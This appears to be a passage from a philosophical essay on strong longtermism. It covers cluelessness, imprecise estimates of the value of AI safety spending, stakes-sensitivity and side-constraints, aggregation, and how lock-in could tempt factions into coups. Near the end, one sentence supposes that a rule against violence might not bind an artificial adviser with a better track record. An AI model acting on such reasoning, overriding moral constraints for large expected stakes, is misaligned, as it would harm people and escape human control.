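These replies show that a person can act rationally despite unawareness. But they would also have been available to the medieval donor, whose plans might have done great harm. They also leave us to decide how good or bad the catchall possibility is. Suppose a project improves the future by 1 unit if we have understood the situation correctly, which has a 50% chance. If the catchall possibility is true instead, the project changes the future by c units on average. The expected change is

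0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × c,

which is positive only if c is above −1. What we know about the familiar possibilities may tell us very little about c.

DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, develops this into an argument that we probably can't compare any two actions by their total consequences. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we must have reason to expect that we would still prefer it if we could add up all its possible consequences. DiGiovanni argues that our understanding is too rough to form that expectation, because we know little about such things as life after superintelligence, and because people who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

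A natural reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so c should be zero. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration should change what we expect from those still undiscovered, so we can no longer assume that good and bad are equally likely. A reader objects that we should then revise our estimates in the direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni replies that the evidence suggests several directions at once and doesn't determine how to combine them.

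Another reply is that good forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so our guesses about the far future are probably better than chance too. DiGiovanni accepts the forecasters' record as weak evidence for this. But forecasters can check their political predictions within a few years, and nobody has checked a guess about an action's total consequences.

DiGiovanni's conclusion is hard to accept because it implies that we may have no impartial reason to think preventing a nuclear war is better than starting one. Some philosophers would take this as proof that the argument contains a mistake. DiGiovanni responds that we can't directly perceive which action has better total consequences, so we should be only as confident as our understanding of those consequences allows. He adds that we can still have other moral reasons, including honesty and compassion, which would count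 heavily against starting a war.

Disagreement remains about whether a strong intuition can outweigh an argument when we can't say exactly where the argument fails. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique of DiGiovanni's argument.

### Arbitrary and imprecise numbers

Greaves and MacAskill admit that their figures for AI safety lack hard evidence, but reply that some numbers are still unreasonable, even if nobody can prove them wrong. To make $1 billion of AI safety work less effective than mosquito nets, they combine three very pessimistic assumptions:

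- only 10¹⁴ people will ever live in the future
- the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%
- the money would prevent 0.001% of such catastrophes

The work would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable. They also doubt that it belongs in any reasonable set of probability functions, though they are less sure of that.

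All three assumptions concern how much good the money does, not whether it does harm. Safety research could backfire, for example by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the research is at least as likely to make things worse as to succeed. But even if a backfire is less likely than success, it could do more harm than success would do good.

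On their own figures, the AI programme does as much good as saving 100 lives per $100 if 10¹⁴ people will live. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of doing that much good and a 40% chance of backfiring. If a backfire does equal harm, the programme still saves 20 lives per $100 in expectation, 800 times as many as nets. If a backfire does twice as much harm, the programme loses 20 lives per $100 in expectation. Its expected value is zero if a backfire does 1.5 times as much harm as success does good. Anyone whose estimates of this ratio range from 1 to 2 can't rank the programme against nets, even if they count only the nets' near-term benefits.

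Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. In a well-known experiment, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains an unknown mixture of the two. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. Someone who is averse to ambiguity might choose nets because the evidence for them is better.

Greaves and MacAskill consider the preference irrational, but also argue that it wouldn't favour nets, because an altruist should care about how uncertain the state of the world is, not how uncertain their own contribution is. Suppose you will receive $100 if the next ball from the unknown urn is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black removes all uncertainty about what you will receive, even though the new bet has unknown odds. Since the risk of extinction is already very uncertain, they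 see no reason to think efforts to reduce it make the world's prospects more ambiguous. This is a good answer to someone who simply dislikes unknown odds, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the effort will do good or harm.

### Whether anything could refute the argument

Vaden Masrani makes the broader argument that expected values over possible futures are meaningless. Ben Chugg, in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, builds on this to argue that no evidence could refute strong longtermism. One person can say that AI safety work will reduce existential risk by 5% and another that it will reduce it by 10⁻¹⁹%, and no data can show who is right. If the smaller figure seems to defeat the argument, a supporter can assume more future people. With Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ digital lives, even a reduction of 10⁻¹⁹% would save 10³⁷ lives in expectation.

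Chugg is right that we shouldn't treat such figures as equivalent to medical trial results. But supporters can't choose the number of future people quite so freely, because it depends on estimates of how many galaxies civilisation could reach and how much energy those galaxies contain. A larger future also magnifies any harm an action might do. New evidence can change the argument's force too. For example, discovering that humanity will always face a high risk of extinction would greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction this century.

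Readers of Chugg's essay suggested judging people's estimates by their forecasting records. One of them doubted that we can usefully check probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁹, or perhaps even below 1 in 1,000, but thought we should distrust precise claims about tiny probabilities from people who misjudge ordinary ones. This approach lets us test forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but not the claim that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

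The same reader argued that avoiding numbers doesn't help, because people who say they can't estimate a probability still make decisions as if their intuitions were reliable. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see which assumption matters most. Chugg replied that attaching probabilities to unknowable events creates false security, and that it is better to expect mistakes and stay able to correct them. People can write down estimates and still stay able to correct mistakes, but Chugg's warning is especially relevant to lock-in, which could make a mistake impossible to correct.

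### Research, open options and delay

If we don't know which action is better, an obvious response is to find out. Suppose the government could learn from a study, before it decides, whether delaying AGI would raise the rival's chance to 24% or to 30%.

| Plan | If the true figure is 24% | If the true figure is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up now | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Slow down now | 68.68 | 64.6 |
| Wait for the study, then choose | 68.68 | 67.2 |

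Waiting for the study is never worse than speeding up or slowing down immediately, and is sometimes better. It therefore has the highest expected value whatever probabilities the government assigns to the two figures, as long as neither is zero. Research can be clearly worthwhile even when a decision-maker can't rank the options it would inform.

This assumes that the study costs nothing, arrives in time and settles the question. If it only narrowed the range to between 25% and 28%, the government still couldn't rank the policies, because the balance point is about 26.2%. Waiting also carries risks, because AGI gets closer if companies keep working during the study, and the rival catches up if they stop. Publishing the results could also do harm, for instance by convincing the rival that it can still win. The table leaves out these effects, which could be large enough to make the study itself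 impossible to rank.

Saving money for later has similar limits. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that even a 90% chance of a future government misusing a fund within a century amounts to an annual risk of only about 2%, which investment returns could offset. They cite Benjamin Franklin's gifts of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, which had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million by 1990. Money can therefore last for two centuries, but the people who inherit it may still not know which actions improve the far future. DiGiovanni argues that leaving decisions to later generations doesn't solve this problem, because we are also unsure how our savings will affect what they do.

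The case for delay seems clearest when a choice would be irreversible. Suppose the world must choose between two permanent constitutions, one worth 100 and the other worth 40. If people have a 60% chance of picking the better one now, choosing immediately is worth 76. If a century of thought would raise that to 80%, choosing later is worth 88. But a dictator might seize power in the meantime and lock in a future worth 10. With q as the probability of this, waiting is better when

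(1 − q) × 88 + q × 10 > 76,

which means when q is below about 15%. Someone who is confident that q is 5% should wait. Someone whose credences range from 5% to 25% can't rank the two choices.

Keeping options open also keeps them open for people with bad values, as with a constitution that lets a majority abolish future elections. Whether flexibility is good therefore depends on who is likely to use it. That may be easier to predict than how a particular set of values would turn out over a billion years, but it is still a judgement about the distant future.

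A different remedy is to rely less on any single calculation. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* borrows a method that Karnofsky calls cluster thinking, which considers a decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of each. Someone using it might prefer a malaria programme with a good record to a draft treaty on space, even if one model gives the treaty an enormous expected value. This guards against errors in that model. DiGiovanni objects that we still need a reason to think the method favours actions with better total consequences. Success with ordinary projects is some evidence of that, but those projects produce results within decades, so we can learn little from them about effects over millions of years.

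DiGiovanni notes that what an altruist should do depends on where they think the argument for cluelessness fails. If they think we may set aside effects we can't predict, they should probably favour causes with near-term benefits, such as mosquito nets, though it isn't clear how to decide which effects to set aside. If they think we should always make a best guess, they need to include in it even the strangest possibilities they can think of. If they think only cautious steps are justified, they might save their money or pay for research. Someone who accepts the whole argument would have to base their choices on moral reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as keeping promises or helping people in front of them.

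## Whether enormous stakes can justify harmful acts

Most people think there are things they must not do to others, such as killing or defrauding them, even to bring about a better outcome. Critics of longtermism fear that people who think in astronomical numbers will stop respecting these limits. If 10²⁴ lives depend on which values become permanent, a leader might consider lies, censorship or even war justified for slightly better odds of a good outcome. Critics also fear that people will neglect those in need today, because present suffering affects far fewer people.

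### The political critique

In *The Hinge of History*, Peter Singer (2021) warns that viewing current problems through the lens of existential risk can shrink them "to almost nothing" and can provide a rationale for almost anything that improves humanity's chance of spreading beyond Earth. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used their thousand-year Reich to justify extermination and slavery. Singer doesn't suggest that anyone who now believes we live at the hinge of history would accept atrocities, but he adds that Marx never imagined that a regime governing in his name would terrorise its people.

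Émile Torres makes a fiercer attack in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), calling longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" with all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point, which adds

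10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 1 million

lives in expectation. Torres says they would have to toss a coin.

Torres also quotes Bostrom, who described the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, as "mere ripples" in the big picture, and warned against wasting resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Beckstead's dissertation suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Torres replies that many countries are poor partly because of colonialism and exploitation, and that longtermism gives the wealthy a "moral excuse" to ignore poverty and climate change. Crary (2023) calls longtermism a "toxic ideology". Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future* (2026) accepts that we have obligations to future generations, but says that talk of them can become an excuse to delay justice for communities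 already harmed by mining and pollution.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres often misrepresents longtermists and overlooks how much they disagree. The buttons are a fair test for someone who accepts the total view and thinks we must always do what has the highest expected value. Beckstead's suggestion is easier to reject, because it depends on faster innovation improving the far future, and nobody knows whether it does.

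The critics object both to harming people and to failing to help them. Most non-utilitarian moral theories prohibit harm more strictly than neglect, so an answer to one objection may not answer the other.

### From what is best to what one ought to do

Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions they face today, people ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. It doesn't follow from the claim that such options have the best expected consequences alone, because side-constraints, such as the right not to be killed, may forbid some ways of doing good, and prerogatives may permit people to favour their own lives, projects and families over a better outcome.

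Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap with a "stakes-sensitivity argument":

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

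They support the first premise by pointing out that few people accept Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may also have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The second premise is most plausible for someone deciding how to spend money already set aside for charity. Giving it to AI safety research instead of mosquito nets violates nobody's rights and costs the donor nothing extra.

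The argument doesn't justify atrocities, because it applies only when no serious moral constraint rules out the act. Greaves and MacAskill's proof that the best options overall are also close to the best for the far future is similarly limited, because it excludes options that do net harm in the near future. In a footnote, they ask whether good long-term effects could have justified the guillotine in the French Revolution. They think not, because constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

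This answers the charge that their argument recommends violence, but it leaves open what to do when the option with the best long-term effects does violate a serious constraint.

### When constraints have thresholds

Some people think that certain acts, such as torture, are wrong however many galaxies are at stake. The philosopher Richard Chappell points out in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* that the first premise is compatible with this view.

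Many philosophers instead think that constraints give way when enough is at stake. Suppose someone believes it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others, but permissible to save a million. If they also count expected lives, and 10²⁴ lives are at stake, they may kill to improve the odds of survival by

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone might claim an effect of this size for almost any murder. If a person who starts with a demanding rule against killing accepts such claims as justification, the rule will forbid almost nothing.

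One reply is Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that "more than mere ex ante goodness" may be needed to justify violating a serious constraint. "Ex ante" means judged by what people can expect before they know the outcome. On this view, the killer must have good reason to believe that the killing will save a million people, and a tiny chance of saving vastly more is not enough. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why a long shot can be a good reason to give money but not to kill. A natural explanation is that the killer is gambling with somebody else's life, unlike a donor, who gambles with their own money.

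Constraints can also affect how people spend money. The second premise assumes that the money is the donor's to direct. If a country grew rich partly by exploiting others, or its emissions are flooding their land, it may owe them some of its wealth. A debtor can't refuse to repay a loan because a charity would use the money better. This is the most persuasive part of the complaint about neglect, but it doesn't settle what people should do with money they don't owe.

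Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, find that conflicts between longtermism and values such as justice, freedom and democracy are less obvious on closer inspection, and that some of these values might even support longtermism. Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have rights, but that these are less stringent than those of people alive now, other things being equal. That view is consistent with moderate longtermism but not with strong longtermism.

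### Favouring one's own projects

In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. Unruh argues that people must help others often enough but may choose whom to help and how, so working for the far future is one of many good ways to meet the duty.

Chappell replies by imagining a person whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save a drowning stranger. It would be indecent not to press it, even for someone whose chosen cause is music. Suppose there is also a button that supports the arts, and pressing either button disables the other. Some people may think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the lifeguard's button would also prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would clearly be wrong.

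The story shows that the size of the stakes affects what people may do, even when they are only choosing whom to help. But the button is certain to work, while a gift to AI safety research will almost certainly change nothing, so someone can accept the conclusion about the genocide and still think they may give to an orchestra instead.

Chappell also thinks philosophers pay too much attention to duty, because good people want to know what they have most reason to do, not just the least they can get away with. Deontic strong longtermism might be true as a claim about what we have most reason to do, even if ignoring it violated no duty. A willing donor could still act on this weaker claim, but it would give a government little reason to force anyone to contribute.

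Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be an absolute limit on how much morality can require people to sacrifice, but they think that society, and at least the vast majority of individuals in rich countries, are nowhere near that limit.

### Many small claims against one grave claim

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that people don't always have a duty to produce value, even when the amount is large. He uses an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think they should free him, however many viewers it annoys. But if the viewers' enjoyment adds up, leaving Jones there would be the better outcome if the audience were large enough.

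Mogensen uses a series of comparisons to answer the objection that small pleasures can never add up to more than one person's agony. Relieving a great many people of slightly milder pain is better than relieving Jones. Relieving far more people of even milder pain is better still, and so on until the pain is no worse than missing a football match. Since "better than" is transitive, saving the match for enough viewers is better than saving Jones.

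Mogensen argues that the same series may not show that we ought to leave Jones there, because "ought to do this rather than that" may not be transitive. In his example, a train is about to kill five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing them, rather than let the five die. But you ought to let the five die rather than push that same person in front of the train, which would stop it but leave them with a life barely worth living. If "ought" were transitive, it would follow that you ought to divert the train rather than push the person, even though pushing them would be better for them and worse for nobody.

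Work on the far future typically offers each person a tiny chance of a large benefit. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) gives the example of a philanthropist who can either treat ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people.

| Arthur's choice | People helped | Cut in each person's risk of death | Expected lives saved |
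|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients | 10 | Almost 100% | About 10 |
| Fund the research | 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 50 |

The research saves five times as many lives in expectation, but each patient has a much stronger claim to help than any citizen does. Some philosophers allow weaker claims to be added up only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the stronger one. Curran counts a smaller harm as relevant if a person may let someone else suffer the larger harm to avoid it. Anyone who could save a choking child by crossing a slightly dangerous road ought to cross it. Tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant to near-certain death, and Arthur must treat the patients.

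An AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million citizens or none of them, so Arthur can be almost certain that his money will save nobody. If the citizens faced independent risks, he could reasonably say that he was saving the 50 people who would otherwise die, whoever they are.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, traces the conflict to the principle that high enough stakes override other moral considerations. That principle seems right when someone lies to save ten lives, since each of the ten has a stronger claim than the person deceived, but wrong when someone lets a person die to prevent an enormous number of broken fingernails. Heikkinen thinks preventing extinction may resemble the fingernail case, because being brought into existence is arguably a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty.

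Heikkinen suggests that if claims must be about equally serious before we add them up, longtermists should perhaps concentrate on futures with the worst suffering. Preventing a permanent regime that tortured its subjects would then be a much higher priority than preventing a permanent constitution that left everyone slightly less happy. But this may not satisfy people who object to aggregation, if each possible victim has only a tiny chance of rescue. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against views that limit aggregation than to accommodate them.

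Greaves and MacAskill think such views would rule out too many duties. A British person deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet may have had a duty to fight. The same can be true of voting or cutting carbon emissions. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of these examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

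Curran describes a more difficult case for these views in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city's 10 million people. A government can either remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or treat one dying patient. A theory that compares claims one at a time favours the patient, which Curran admits is hard to accept. Curran suggests that a government could justify protecting people from natural disasters as a programme, because over time it can expect to save somebody. If 10,000 such cities faced independent volcanoes, for example, the chance of at least one eruption without protection would be over 99%.

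Extinction can happen only once, so the same defence doesn't work for it. But a large effort to reduce a high risk might not need that defence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, and a worldwide programme could halve it. Each living person's chance of survival would rise by five percentage points, so their claim to protection would no longer be trivial. Curran doubts that we can change the distant future with a probability anywhere near this high.

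Refusing to add up small risks also causes problems for ordinary public health. Mosquito nets and vaccines slightly reduce each recipient's risk of death, so treating one patient who would otherwise certainly die could take priority over providing them. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Tomi Francis argues that even people who limit aggregation should sometimes give priority to sparing many people a small risk of serious harm.

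Mogensen also questions whether the value of the future creates duties when our choices determine who will exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that any climate policy will change who those people are. Ignoring effects on them for that reason, they argue, would remove most of the reason to act on climate change.

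### Whether plots have good consequences

Someone who rejects all constraints can still oppose violence because it usually backfires. Suppose a group wants to seize power and lock in values it believes are better. If they are better and power doesn't corrupt the group, the future gains 10 units of value. Otherwise it loses 30. The plot has positive expected value only if the chance that both conditions hold is above 75%.

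Singer's examples suggest that groups sure enough of their cause to use terror are usually wrong. If only one such group in ten is right, the expected change is

(0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 30) = −26.

A larger future multiplies a plan's possible gains and losses equally, so it can't turn a bad plan into a good one. Breaking the rules can also discredit a cause. Longtermism, for example, lost much of its reputation through its ties to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist work before a jury convicted him of fraud.

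But this protection depends on the probabilities. A group that thinks it has an 80% chance of being right will calculate a gain of 2 units. If a unit stands for 10²² lives, the deaths from the coup barely change the total. In an online discussion of Singer's essay, one reader argued that any theory that ranks problems by importance can be used to justify atrocities, and that what matters is whether its supporters firmly reject violence. Another replied that theories with strong constraints forbid atrocities on principle, while utilitarians reject them only because they expect bad consequences.

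Utilitarians can make the protection firmer by adopting a rule against violence and refusing to recalculate in each case. People are poor judges of plans that would give them power, so following the rule will probably have better results than looking for exceptions. Such a rule might restrain people almost as well as a belief in rights. But its justification depends on people's poor judgement, so it might not bind an adviser, human or artificial, with a much better record. It also treats the plotters' overconfidence as the mistake, whereas most people would say a massacre is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victims.

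Singer proposes a different safeguard, reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people living now or soon. He says reducing poverty and improving education are as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else. Readers doubted this, since it would be surprising if these measures reduced existential risk as effectively as work aimed directly at it. His safeguard is more convincing as a limit on how to pursue safety, one that would allow vaccines and arms treaties but not terror.

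### Preventing lock-in by force

The prospect of lock-in weakens one of the main reasons people accept defeat peacefully. A party that loses an election can hope to win the next one. If it believes the winner's values will become permanent, it may think that this is its last chance.

Suppose each of two factions values a future it controls at 100, a future its rival controls at 20, and a shared future at 90. If only one faction tries to seize control, it succeeds 95% of the time, and otherwise its rival takes over. If both try, they have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The table shows the expected value by one faction's own standards.

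| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival tries to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 90 | 24 |
| Try to seize control | 96 | 54 |

Each faction does better by trying to seize control, whatever the other does, but if both try, each can expect 54 instead of the 90 it would get if neither did. Both can say they are acting for the sake of the light cone. Making the future larger doesn't change the ranking, but it makes broken promises and war deaths look negligible by comparison.

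Better inspections could change the ranking. If they cut the chance of a successful surprise seizure to 80%, a lone attempt would be worth only 84, and each faction would do better to hold back if it expected the other to hold back too. Raising the value of a shared future above 96 would have the same effect. A deal to divide the galaxies might achieve this.

People may also care less about which group wins when they think about the distant future. In a *Summary thread* on *Essays on Longtermism*, Schubert, Caviola and colleagues describe asking Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for people anywhere. The further in the future the recipients would live, the more participants favoured the global charity. Most of this effect remained when the researchers told participants to assume the United States would still exist. This is encouraging, but giving to a charity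 is very different from letting a rival gain permanent power.

Most theories of rights allow proportionate force against someone who is trying to seize power, so respecting rights doesn't mean letting a tyrant lock in their values. But each faction could describe its own seizure of power as self-defence. Bostrom has at times listed pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as possible responses to existential threats, and a faction could use either to entrench itself, as in the Strong World Government case.

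One test is whether a measure also binds the people who impose it. A temporary ban on claiming other star systems passes if it applies to everyone, but letting one party appoint itself guardian of the future does not. The test is imperfect, because a rule can apply to everyone and still favour those already in power. For example, a ban on developing AGI would suit a country that had already built it.

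Even a fair rule against lock-in must itself be hard to repeal, which creates the lock-in paradox. Its creators impose it on later generations, who can't consent and might have good reasons to repeal it. This is part of what the creators object to in lock-in. They can reduce the problem by entrenching as little as possible.

### How technology leaders use the language

Some people developing advanced AI already talk about the future on this scale. According to The Information's *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the ‘Light Cone’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked at the company about colonising the light cone. The article relies on one unnamed person who had heard him speak about superintelligence and settling other star systems. The phrase "light cone of all future value" is often attributed to Altman.

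Torres gives examples of investors comparing AI with nearer problems. Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, who has funded research on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was runaway warming. He has also suggested that getting AI right would make the other risks more manageable. In 2014 Peter Thiel complained that people gave climate change far too much attention and AI far too little.

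These remarks show that some wealthy and powerful people judge priorities by what might happen to the whole future, though none of the remarks endorses breaking rules or harming anyone. Tallinn could also be right about runaway warming without thinking that climate change matters little. If rival companies or governments each believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the light cone, they have a reason to race even if they would all prefer to slow down.
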